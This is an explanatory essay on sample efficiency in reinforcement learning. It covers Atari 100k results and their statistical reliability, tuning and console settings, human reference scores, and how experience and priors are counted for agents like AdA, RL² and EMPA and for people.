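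MEME beat the human tester at all 57 games within 390 million frames, about 75 days of play per game, compared with 78 billion frames for Agent57. The "200x" in the paper's title comes from these totals, which depend on each program's slowest game. Game by game, the median speedup was 35 times, ranging from 9 times for Road Runner to 721 times for Skiing.

At 200 million frames, the amount DQN had, MEME outscored the tester on 54 games and MuZero did so on 49. MuZero had the higher median, 1,006% against 848%, but at the 5th percentile of games MEME scored 100% and MuZero 28%. For someone interested in general ability, MEME's result is more impressive because it did adequately on nearly every game. Kapturowski and colleagues also trained MEME for a billion frames to check that its faster learning had not lowered its final performance. Its median rose to 1,185%, still below Agent57's 1,933%,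 though Agent57 had 90 times as many frames.

MEME still learns much more slowly than humans, since its 75 days are about 900 times the tester's two hours. Like DQN, it trains separately on each game. Kapturowski and colleagues suggest trying to get similar results with a single network for all the games.

### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still improving on Atari 100k, though the recent gains look smaller than those of 2019 to 2023. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports a new best interquartile mean and a new best optimality gap, which measures how far a program falls short of human level on average and gives no credit for scores above it. The paper's program builds on Simulus, a 2025 world model that represents the screen as a set of discrete codes, or tokens.

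*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a program that uses one model for all 26 games and scores 110.4%. STORM, another program with a learned simulator, scored 114.2% when the same team reran it. A shared model can therefore do nearly as well as a strong rival. DQN could not have shown this because it trained a separate network for each of its 49 games.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, worked on BBF instead. Their program, MeanQ-BBF, trains five BBF networks side by side and averages their estimates, which cancels out some of their individual errors. To save computing time, they ran both programs at a replay ratio of 2. The interquartile mean rose from 84% for BBF to 96% for MeanQ-BBF, which was better at 15 of the 26 games but needed about eight times as much computing. Making a single BBF network about five times as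 large lowered the score to 72%. They expect MeanQ-BBF to improve at higher replay ratios, as BBF does, but did not test this.

The table lists the main figures. A dash means the table gives no figure from the source in the last column. The programs did not all run under the same conditions, so small differences mean little.

| Program | Play per game | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Source |
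| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN (2015) | 38 days | 220% | 96% | – | Ye and colleagues |
| SimPLe (2019) | 2 hours | – | 14% | – | Ye and colleagues |
| SPR (2021) | 2 hours | – | – | 43% | *NASDAQ* |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 194% | 109% | – | Ye and colleagues |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 2 hours | – | – | 54% | *NASDAQ* |
| BBF, replay ratio 8 (2023) | 2 hours | – | – | above 100% | Schwarzer and colleagues |
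| BBF, replay ratio 2 | 2 hours | – | – | 84% | Feigenbaum and colleagues |
| MeanQ-BBF, replay ratio 2 (2026) | 2 hours | – | – | 96% | Feigenbaum and colleagues |

Researchers used to describe the Atari games as a test of general ability. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, still presented them as a challenge to build AI with "general competency across dozens of Atari 2600 games". Papers from 2026 mostly describe Atari 100k more modestly. According to *Optimistic World Models* (2026), it is meant to evaluate "the data efficiency of RL [reinforcement learning] algorithms". Feigenbaum and colleagues want efficient algorithms for fields such as robotics and healthcare, where collecting data can be slow, expensive or risky. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* uses the benchmark to check that a method also works outside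 the grid-based games already tested.

Researchers still sometimes compare Atari-playing programs with human intelligence. *JAXtari* (2026), which presents a fast, easily modified version of the Atari software, cites a paper called "Deep reinforcement learning agents are not even close to human intelligence". Researchers could use modified games to test for the flexibility that Lake and his co-authors found missing in DQN, such as whether a program can still play after the colours change.

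The modest description fits the standard benchmark better. A typical program starts each game with an untrained network, learns that game and stops. Its score measures how well the algorithm uses two hours of data from a simple video game, which helps in choosing an algorithm. It does not measure whether learning 25 of the games would help the program learn the 26th faster, the kind of improvement Harlow measured in his monkeys.

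## How far the Atari 100k figures can be trusted

An Atari 100k score is meant to measure how well an algorithm uses two hours of play. It also depends on how carefully researchers set up the older algorithms for comparison, how many times they train on each game, and which settings they choose for the simulated console. Some of these choices can change a score as much as a better algorithm does.

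### Older programs with better settings

In the first Atari 100k study, Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe, their program with a learned simulator, mainly with Rainbow, whose default settings were meant for runs of 50 million decisions. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, found that with those settings Rainbow scored below random play at 12 of the 26 games after 100,000 decisions. Kaiser and colleagues had adjusted a version of Rainbow for shorter runs, but its median was still only 2.3% of the human score, against 10.2% for SimPLe.

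In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, the DeepMind researchers van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) adjusted Rainbow for two hours of play. Their version updates its network after every decision instead of every fourth, counts real rewards 20 decisions ahead instead of three, and starts learning after 1,600 decisions instead of 20,000, which is a fifth of the 100,000 allowed. It matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 decisions, was about 25% ahead by 100,000, and scored higher in 17 of the 26 games. The researchers had not tuned it exhaustively.

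Kielak went further, to eight updates per decision, and argued that SimPLe was efficient because it trained more on the same data, not because of its simulator. Simulated practice cannot contain more information about the real game than the recordings used to train the simulator, but it gives the program many more chances to learn from them. On Freeway, where SimPLe had seemed more than ten times as efficient as Rainbow, SimPLe scored 16.7 and Kielak's Rainbow scored 25. Kielak's program also finished training within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

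Neither study shows that learned simulators are useless. The DeepMind team expected them to help more with choosing moves than with generating practice data. EfficientZero, which uses its model to choose moves, later scored much higher than either version of Rainbow.

### A median that jumps

Kielak's Rainbow and SimPLe each won 13 of the 26 games, but Rainbow's median score was twice SimPLe's. The median of 26 scores is the midpoint of the middle two, which for Kielak's Rainbow were Kangaroo at 18.8% and James Bond at 22.0%. The next scores down were Demon Attack at 17.5% and Alien at 9.6%.

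Suppose Kielak had trained the program again and it had scored 5% at both Kangaroo and James Bond, with every other score unchanged. The middle two games would then be Demon Attack and Alien, and the median would drop by a third, to 13.5%. But the 12 lowest scores could all fall to zero without changing the median. The table uses Kielak's score for each game to show how such changes affect three common summaries.

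| Summary of the 26 scores | Kielak's Rainbow | Rainbow after two bad games | SimPLe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 20.4% | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| Interquartile mean | 17.3% | 15.1% | 18.0% |
| Mean | 29.1% | 28.0% | 37.5% |

Rainbow is far ahead on the median, SimPLe is well ahead on the mean, and the two are nearly level on the interquartile mean. SimPLe's mean is high largely because of Crazy Climber (197%) and Boxing (188%).

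In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured how much luck affects published medians. They trained several influential Atari 100k programs 100 times on each of the 26 games, using the equivalent of at least 2,400 days on one graphics processor. Most earlier teams had trained three or five times per game. They then drew small sets of runs at random from their 100 to see what medians such a team might have published.

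The medians varied so much that they stabilized only after 50 to 100 runs per game. Detecting a 25% improvement of one program over another by comparing medians took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Even with 100 runs each, two experiments with the same program could differ by 20%. Some published rankings did not hold up when the programs were rerun. For example, Kielak's Rainbow had a higher published median than the DeepMind team's version, but the reruns suggest that the DeepMind version may be better.

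A difference in scoring also reversed another ranking. CURL, a program that also builds on Rainbow, had looked better than DeepMind's version of Rainbow only because the CURL paper reported the highest score from ten tests during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DeepMind's version the same way, it came out far above CURL's published result.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because it varies less than the median from one set of runs to another. For SPR, one of the programs they tested, the expected median with three runs differed from the median with 100 runs by 5 percentage points, while the interquartile mean differed by 0.6. They also recommend publishing a range instead of a single figure. Researchers calculate it by randomly drawing a new set of runs for each game from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculating the summary. They do this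 thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the range. This works well with about ten runs per game, but with three the range is too narrow.

Some researchers have followed this advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses both tools because a few unusually good runs can inflate a mean.

The interquartile mean has a serious drawback as evidence of generality, because it leaves out the worst quarter of the scores. Failing completely at six of the 26 games lowers it no more than merely doing badly at them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the optimality gap, which counts every shortfall from human level, or the mean of the worst quarter. Among programs trained for 200 million frames, they found that newer ones often had better averages but seemed to do worse at the games where they were below human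 level.

Luck can't plausibly explain the large differences on Atari 100k, such as the one between SimPLe's median of 14% and EfficientZero's 109%. But the gap of about four points between STORM and the single model that plays all 26 games is too small to show which program learns faster, unless the figures are reported with narrow uncertainty ranges.

### Practice outside the budget

Researchers choose settings such as the number of updates per decision before they report a score, usually by trying several values and keeping the best. Kielak chose eight updates this way. The benchmark's limit of 100,000 decisions applies only to a single run, so it excludes the decisions used in earlier trials.

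According to Agarwal and colleagues, the SUNRISE paper, on another Atari 100k program, reported the best of eight combinations of settings for each game, after running each combination three times. That makes 24 runs per game, or 2.4 million decisions, so a score that supposedly reflects two hours of play took about 44 hours of play to produce.

Choosing the best of several results also inflates the score by chance. Suppose the eight settings make no difference, and single runs average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averages of three runs will have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of eight such averages will typically be about 28%. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by applying SUNRISE's procedure to the DeepMind version of Rainbow, with a setting that had no effect. The procedure alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

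It isn't obvious that tuning runs should count as the program's experience, since the program keeps no recordings from them and gets only a handful of settings. If those settings work for any game, the designers need to tune only once, and the amount of tuning per game shrinks as the program learns more games. If they work only for the games used in tuning, a new game may need dozens of hours of its own tuning runs. The amount of uncounted play per game therefore depends on how well the settings transfer.

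To test for this, Machado and colleagues recommend choosing settings on a few games and testing on the others, as Bellemare and colleagues did when they introduced the Atari software. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers did not always do this, and that some tuned their programs separately for each game.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF, their fast-learning program, on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark. These games were much harder for BBF than the usual 26, but the difference was even larger for DQN, whose designers did not use Atari 100k. On each set, BBF roughly matched DQN's score with 1/500 as much play. This is good evidence that BBF's settings are no more specially suited to the 26 games than DQN's are, though it does not show that BBF plays the other 29 well.

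Settings that work well at one training budget can do badly at another. Rainbow's settings performed poorly when researchers cut its training from 50 million decisions to 100,000. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) shows that short runs can also hide a setting's effect over longer ones. Reducing the batch size, the number of recorded moves a program studies in each update, made little difference to three Atari 100k programs within the usual budget. It made a much larger difference when they trained for 30 million frames, where smaller batches let them keep improving.

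*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score for how consistently the same settings work best under different training conditions. Pablo Samuel Castro, a co-author, later wrote in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) that the programs were quite sensitive to their settings, and that both this sensitivity and the resulting rankings varied widely from game to game. Published settings are therefore a reasonable first guess for a new game with the same budget, but a poor guide to longer training.

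### The simulated console

The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, so the same sequence of joystick movements always leads to the same result. A program can exploit this by memorising a good sequence without using the screen. To show how well this works, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, a program that records the action sequences it has tried, repeats the best one, and occasionally tries a random change. After 50 million frames it averaged 1,432 points at Space Invaders, against 673 for DQN, and 6,909 at Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN.

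Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions", a 25% chance on every frame that the console repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score fell to 148 at Space Invaders and 308 at Asterix, while DQN's barely changed at Space Invaders (687) and dropped by about a tenth at Asterix (3,123). Starting each game with a random number of idle moves, a common alternative, still lets programs like the Brute do well.

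Memorisation is probably a smaller problem for Atari 100k than for longer training. The Brute had 125 times as much play as the benchmark allows, and finding good sequences of actions by trial and error takes a lot of play. BBF also performed about as well as DQN when Schwarzer and colleagues trained it with sticky actions, so its results are unlikely to come from memorisation.

Other settings also have large effects. Castro points out that researchers define their algorithms mathematically for a learner that sees the complete state of its surroundings, but run them on software that works differently. An Atari program normally sees only four recent screens and holds each action for four frames. DQN's performance on five games changed a great deal when Castro varied these numbers. Software packages also differ in whether losing a life ends a round of training. Two popular ones end the round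 by default and two do not, so teams that use the same algorithm and games may be training their programs on different tasks.

Designers also alter the reward. Many programs count any gain as one point, which makes it easier to use the same settings for every game. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that this teaches a program to avoid strikes in Bowling. A perfect game brings a single reward of 300 points, which the program counts as one point, so it gets more reward by knocking the pins down one at a time.

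Toromanoff and colleagues also retrained Rainbow for 200 million frames under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend: sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions available, and no signal when the player loses a life. On a scale where 100% is the human world record, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. This 1.59-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap under matching rules between DQN and Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN. The figures are rough because most games had only one training run, but they show why scores from different papers are hard to compare.

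### The human at 100%

The usual human reference is also modest compared with world records. Toromanoff and colleagues found records for 58 of the games. The median record is about 4,400% on the standard scale, so a program that matches the tester at a typical game has gone only about 2% of the way from random play to the record. Rainbow-IQN, which combines two leading programs of the time, covered a median of 3.1% of that distance after 200 million frames. Calling such programs "superhuman" because they beat the tester is misleading.

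However, records are a poor measure of learning speed. The people who set them may have practised for years, and Agarwal and colleagues note that many records took hours of continuous play, while programs usually get 30 minutes per round. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed that limit, Rainbow's median rose only from 2.61% to 2.83%. A tester who practised for about two hours is a much fairer comparison for a benchmark that gives programs two hours of play.

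But the tester is still only one person, whose scores can be easy to beat, as the two scientists showed when they tried Frostbite. A score of 100% is therefore not the best a person can do in two hours.

The reference scores also vary between papers. The human score at Boxing is 4.3 points in Kielak's table, but 12.1 on the scale behind DreamerV3's 683%. DreamerV3's 82 points would be about 2,040% on Kielak's scale. SimPLe's 7.8 points are superhuman on Kielak's scale (188%) but below human level on the other (64%). These differences may also explain why SimPLe's median is 10% in Kielak's paper and 14% in the figures from Ye and colleagues.

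### Rankings over longer training

Atari 100k would be better evidence of general ability if the programs that lead after 100,000 decisions also led after 200 million frames. Few teams have checked, partly because the longer training takes so much computing time. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, it takes about a week per game on one graphics processor, or more than a year for the full set of games.

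The most direct evidence is against using Atari 100k scores to predict final performance. IQN trailed a simpler design in Korkmaz's short runs but does better in long ones. SimPLe also lost its early lead over PPO, and Kaiser and colleagues note that programs with learned simulators often improve quickly at first but level off at lower scores.

BBF may be an exception. Earlier studies had found that many sample-efficient programs stop improving when they train for longer than their designers intended, so Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF and two related programs for a million decisions without changing their settings. Castro cites the experiment as a check that BBF could continue to improve. But a million decisions is 2% of DQN's training, so the test cannot show where BBF would rank at 200 million frames.

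The two versions of Rainbow show that a ranking applies to an algorithm together with its settings. With its original settings, Rainbow was among the best programs at 200 million frames but often worse than random play at 100,000 decisions. With three changes, it led at 100,000 decisions. If two algorithms swap ranks between training budgets, it can therefore mean that one suits short training better, or only that nobody adjusted the other for it.

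Rankings can change even when the training budget stays the same. Castro found that the choice of Atari games could dramatically change whether DQN or Rainbow came out ahead. Agarwal and colleagues found that, after 200 million frames, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above 200% of the human score but fewer above lower thresholds, so IQN is the better choice only for someone who prefers very high scores at some games to decent scores at more of them.

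Castro concludes that researchers should stop trying to top the rankings and use the Atari games to study why algorithms behave as they do. That would mean choosing the length of training to suit the question, tuning and testing on separate games, and reporting results game by game instead of relying on averages. Reporting game by game goes further than the 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, which Castro co-wrote and which proposed better averages. It also requires many more runs. Ten runs per game are enough for a reliable confidence interval for an average over 26 games, but Agarwal and colleagues found that even 30 runs were too few for many individual games.

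## What counts as experience: evolution, upbringing and pretraining

Atari 100k counts every decision a program makes from the moment its untrained network starts a game. The human reference counts only two hours of practice, although the professional game tester had already spent years looking at objects, pressing buttons and probably playing other games. Sample efficiency is performance divided by experience, so it depends on when counting starts. Chollet's formula adds prior knowledge to the denominator, but nobody can compute it, so evaluators have to choose a starting point, and their choice can change the result by a factor of a million or more.

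### One agent under three counting rules

DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, learns new tasks about as quickly as people do, but only after an enormous amount of earlier training. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes its training in XLand, a simulated 3D world. In a typical task, the player must work out which objects to bring together to create a black cube, and then hold the cube. An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, in which AdA makes 75 to 300 decisions. The world resets after each attempt, but AdA remembers its earlier attempts at the task. Training ran for 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of continuous play if a step is one decision.

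Suppose AdA masters a new task on its eighth attempt, and the task's attempts are of the maximum length. It has used 2,400 decisions, or a little over five minutes. The table shows how much experience three counting rules would assign to this task. The third rule divides the training among all the tasks the agent can now learn, so its result depends on how many tasks are counted. The table uses four counts: the 30 tasks that Bauer and colleagues designed by hand, the 1,000 they held back for testing, the 25 billion in the training pool, and the 10⁴⁰ or more that XLand can generate.

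| What the tester counts | Decisions charged to the new task |
| --- | --- |
| Only play on the new task | 2,400 |
| All training as well | 100,000,002,400 |
| Training shared over 30 tasks | about 3.3 billion |
| Training shared over 1,000 tasks | about 100 million |
| Training shared over 25 billion tasks | 2,404 |
| Training shared over 10⁴⁰ tasks | 2,400 |

Counting only practice on the new task is useful to someone who already has a copy of AdA and wants to know how long the next task will take. It is flawed as a measure of intelligence, because a system that learned the same task last week needs no more practice and therefore scores as infinitely efficient.

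Counting all training includes the experience a system gained before the test, but it also assigns AdA's full 100 billion steps to each task separately. AdA then appears to need 2,000 times as much experience as a program that needs 50 million decisions per task, the amount DQN had for each Atari game. But if that program had to learn 2,000 XLand tasks from scratch, it would use as much experience as AdA's whole training, and AdA would be ahead on any tasks beyond that. The 100 billion steps also exclude the experience of a smaller network that had already trained on its own and then guided AdA for its first four billion steps.

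One compromise is to divide the training among all the tasks the agent can learn, which applies the copying argument to tasks instead of copies. The result depends almost entirely on how many tasks the tester counts, and that number is easy to inflate. Two XLand tasks count as different if one asks for a black cube and the other for a purple one. AdA also can't learn all of them, since more attempts improved its score on a little over 80% of the test tasks. Each task's share of the training falls below the 2,400 decisions spent on the task itself only if the tester counts at least 42 million tasks. The tester would need to know how many really different tasks the agent can learn, and nobody has a good way to count them.

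If a person also masters the task in 2,400 decisions, the person and AdA are equally efficient under the first rule. Under the second, a 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has made about 3.2 billion decisions at AdA's rate of 7.5 a second, so the person is about 30 times as efficient as AdA. If the person's ancestors count too, AdA is ahead by a factor of billions, because a quadrillion ancestral lives of one day each would come to 6.5 × 10²⁰ decisions.

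Bauer and colleagues chose something close to the first rule. They compared AdA with 100 people on the 30 hand-made tasks, giving each person between one and eight attempts per task. Both improved with more attempts, AdA at least as steeply as the people. The count leaves out the 23 practice tasks that the people first worked through to learn the controls and how XLand works.

### What people bring to a new game

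If people learn quickly because of what they already know, they should learn more slowly when that knowledge doesn't help. Several research groups have tested this with video games.

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, had online workers each spend at least 15 minutes on one of four Atari games they had never played. The workers beat random play within the first minute. In three of the games they reached the professional tester's level before the time was up, though the researchers plotted each person's best score so far, which favors the players. In all four games they took only minutes to pass the score an improved DQN reached after 115 hours. On Frostbite and Venture they also passed its score after 920 hours, but the researchers had chosen those two games because people beat the program at them, and the other two because they don't.

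The researchers then varied what Frostbite players knew before they started. People with no help averaged 356 points in their first game. Those who played a version with the animals blurred into blobs averaged 417, which was not a statistically significant difference. People who watched an 86-second video of a good player averaged 1,144, and people who read the original instruction manual averaged 1,848. Players without help needed about five minutes of play to reach 1,000 points. Reading a short text therefore replaced several minutes of practice but added nothing to the players' frame counts.

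Tsividis and colleagues conclude that knowing about fish and birds hardly matters, and that more general knowledge is useful, such as expecting objects to persist and to be worth investigating. Specific knowledge can even mislead, since new players sometimes think the fish are harmful, as *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* notes. But the blurring test is weak, because the water, ice and igloos stayed recognisable and the scores varied so much that a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

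Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this much more thoroughly. They built a game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. They then redrew it in several ways without changing the layout, reward or shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version, having learned nothing about the goal beforehand.

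| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Lookalike background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
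| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Players did worst when a single change hid a very general regularity, so that they could no longer tell which spots held an object and were worth visiting, or could no longer assume that things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants have a primitive notion of objects by about two months, well before they can quickly recognise particular ones. The figure of 20 minutes is probably too low, because many players gave up on that version even after the researchers more than doubled the pay, and those who quit were presumably not the fastest.

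The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the researchers compared people with a program on a smaller one. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 when meaningless textures replaced the pictures. A program that sought out novelty needed around 4 million actions with either version. That is roughly 1,300 times as many as people needed with the original pictures and 600 times as many with the textures, so familiar pictures explain only a small part of the human lead. But people playing the textured version could still rely on other expectations, including that things fall, that the left key moves a character left and that a game has a goal. When the researchers removed the visual clues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys all at once, they could barely finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

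The program also had priors. It did as well as before on most of the redrawn versions of the game, but needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar. Its image-processing layers apply the same pattern detectors everywhere on the screen, which in effect assumes that things that look alike are alike. Atari programs use layers of this kind too, so their networks have this assumption built in before any training.

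Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues made a princess visible and hid extra rewards in empty space. People assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. Games that people design for other people rarely contain traps like this, so a benchmark made of them makes human priors look more useful than they are.

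People can sometimes judge a game sensibly before playing it. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented 121 board games in the style of tic-tac-toe, nearly all new to their participants. From the written rules and a picture of the empty board, 238 people estimated who was likely to win. For the 78 games where the researchers could calculate the result of perfect play, the estimates tracked it fairly well (R² = 0.62). Someone who has never played a game has an experience count of zero, so a measure that divides by experience is undefined. A model that simulates about six quick games, looking one move ahead in each, can reproduce the participants' judgments. If people do the same, they are practising in their heads, and a count of games played leaves that practice out.

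### Writing the priors into a program

Researchers can estimate how much prior knowledge helps by giving it to a machine, as well as by taking it away from people. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program that starts with concepts like those people seem to have. These include kinds of objects, some of which move by themselves or chase others, and a fixed list of effects that can occur when objects touch, such as pushing, destroying and picking up. Another is that a player wins or loses when the number of some object reaches zero. EMPA looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has observed, plans to touch objects whose effects it hasn't learned yet, and uses the rules as a simulator to plan a win.

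The researchers tested EMPA against 300 people on 90 simple games, drawn as coloured blocks so that nobody could recognise a key or a monster. The score multiplies the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step. In a five-level game called Bait, EMPA won every level in under 1,000 steps, which gives at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. An improved DQN won two levels in 250,000 steps and won no more within a million. If we count only the steps up to its last win, it scores 2/5 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times less.

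EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and ahead of people on about two-thirds of them. The DQN variant was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. When the researchers replaced EMPA's directed exploration with random exploration, it failed completely at many games, so the concepts were not enough without a way to use them.

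This is the best evidence that the right starting knowledge can close a thousandfold gap, but the knowledge fits these particular games unusually well. EMPA's rules come from the same description language that the games are written in, and EMPA receives a list of objects and positions instead of a screen image. For a game with ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ sets of rules, and about 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. A program that learns from pixels doesn't start with a list of possible rule sets.

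*Building AIs that learn and think like people*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that EMPA hard-codes a great deal, that the whole algorithm is tuned to its own set of games, and that the approach would not be feasible for Atari. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether EMPA would work in a world that fits its assumptions less closely. Its score on new steps alone is therefore weak evidence of its generality. Its designers had already done much of the learning, as Deep Blue's engineers had, although EMPA's knowledge covers a whole family of games instead of one.

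### Did evolution do the learning?

No one programmed concepts into people, so their knowledge must have come from childhood or evolution. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that evolution supplied most of it. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Zador says that animals that learn fast build on brain wiring that was already highly structured at birth.

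Zador describes two nested loops. Evolution is the slow outer loop, which adjusts the genome according to how many offspring survive, and learning is the fast inner loop within one life. Training a neural network from scratch has to do the work of both, so its sample count covers both loops, while a child's covers only the inner one. He suggests, half seriously, that supervised learning in networks could as well be called "supervised evolution".

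Zador also estimates how much information the outer loop can pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most about one gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and specifying the target of one connection takes 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome is several hundred thousand times too small for that, so it can only hold rules for growing a brain. Zador thinks this "genomic bottleneck" is useful because compact rules are more likely to carry over to new situations. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem with artificial networks.

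Because of the bottleneck, a tester could measure a learner's priors by how much information they contain instead of how much experience went into them. A newborn inherits at most a gigabyte from evolution, however many creatures lived and died before it. AdA has 353 million adjustable numbers, or weights, which take up about 1.4 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The two differ by a factor of billions in experience but are about equal in storage. Both sizes are upper limits, since much of a genome has nothing to do with the brain and a network can store its knowledge inefficiently. Still, this measure is closer to what Chollet means by priors, and it doesn't require counting the lives that went into evolution.

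Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that evolution fully explains how quickly people learn. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that evolution has probably given people a great deal for vision, hearing and movement. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, for example, but was already good at recognising cars as a small child. But he said that language, and especially mathematics and programming, are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, that suggests people "might have just better machine learning, period".

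No gene can hold knowledge of Python, so Sutskever's argument does show that evolution cannot have supplied that knowledge, but evolution may well have supplied a brain that is good at learning in general. This would fit Zador's view, since he expects the bottleneck to select for compact wiring rules that carry over to new situations. On that reading, Sutskever and Zador disagree less than they seem to. The remaining dispute is whether we inherit mostly knowledge about the world or mostly a better way to learn.

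Upbringing is a bigger problem for Sutskever's argument. Someone who picks up programming at 18 has spent more than a decade reading, following instructions and doing school mathematics. The students in Koedinger's tutoring records learned new skills in a few attempts, but only after lessons on the subject and years of schooling. Sutskever's own example also leaves out earlier learning. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who does nearly as well after 100, and expects the second to have the better career. Patel asks what the second student was doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answers that the student has "it". That may be true, but a good general education could explain the same result.

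Zador's case also has a weakness, which is that burrowing and hunting are finished behaviours, and being born with them doesn't make an animal a fast learner of anything else. Dubey's results fit his view, since the most valuable priors were ones that appear early in infancy, but hiding a prior from adults cannot show whether it came from genes or from the first months of life. People also finished the version with every visual clue removed in about 20 minutes, though their knowledge about pictures couldn't help them. If the keys and gravity had been unfamiliar too, they might have been hopeless, as the researchers nearly were. Any learning ability that remains without both kinds of knowledge would be the best evidence for Sutskever's view, but no one has measured it properly.

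Patel also asks whether childhood or evolution is the human equivalent of pretraining. Sutskever thinks pretraining is meant to serve as both but differs from each. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less than a pretrained model, but knows it more deeply. His view has changed over the years. In a 2016 paper, he and his co-authors attributed the slowness of reinforcement learning largely to "the lack of a good prior" and tried to produce one by training.

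### Slow training that produces a fast learner

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) deliberately set up the two loops in *RL²*. This approach is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) defines it as an outer stage that extracts what a family of tasks has in common and an inner stage that adapts to one task from a small amount of data. The inner stage is then tested on tasks that were not in the outer stage.

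RL² works like this:

1. The researchers draw a task at random from a family, such as a row of slot machines with unknown odds.
2. A network with a memory plays it several times over. At each step it receives the last action and reward along with what it observes, and its memory carries over from one round to the next.
3. When the task changes, the memory is wiped.
4. An ordinary, slow reinforcement-learning method adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the rounds on a task.

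The network cannot collect much reward unless it uses the early rounds to identify the task, so the slow method pushes it to do so. After training, the weights stay fixed. All further learning happens in the memory, which works as a second, much faster learning algorithm.

On short slot-machine problems, with five machines and ten pulls, RL² earned 6.7 on average, against 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy proved optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² earned 439 and the Gittins index 464. On random decision problems, RL² likewise beat every rival after ten rounds but trailed the best one after 100. RL² therefore learns quickly at first but is overtaken as experience grows, as many hand-designed methods are. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the slow outer training method, not the network, because the same network matched the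 Gittins index on slot machines when they trained it to imitate that strategy.

In a maze it had never seen, RL² took about 52 steps to find the target on its first successful run and 39 on its second, then stopped improving. The researchers had trained it on two runs per maze. According to their listed settings, it had also practiced for up to 250 million steps on other mazes, and that practice should count when we judge its ability to learn a new layout in one run.

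AdA follows the same recipe with a larger network and far more varied tasks. An automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. Two of Bauer and colleagues' findings bear on whether its speed is general. Training on 25 billion tasks gave better results on new tasks than training on 200 million, especially on the hardest ones, so variety helped, as it seemed to for Harlow's monkeys. And AdA, trained with at most six attempts per task, stopped improving after 13 attempts. When the researchers trained it with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, it kept improving for more than half an hour of play. How long AdA can keep learning therefore depends on its training, as it did for RL² in the maze.

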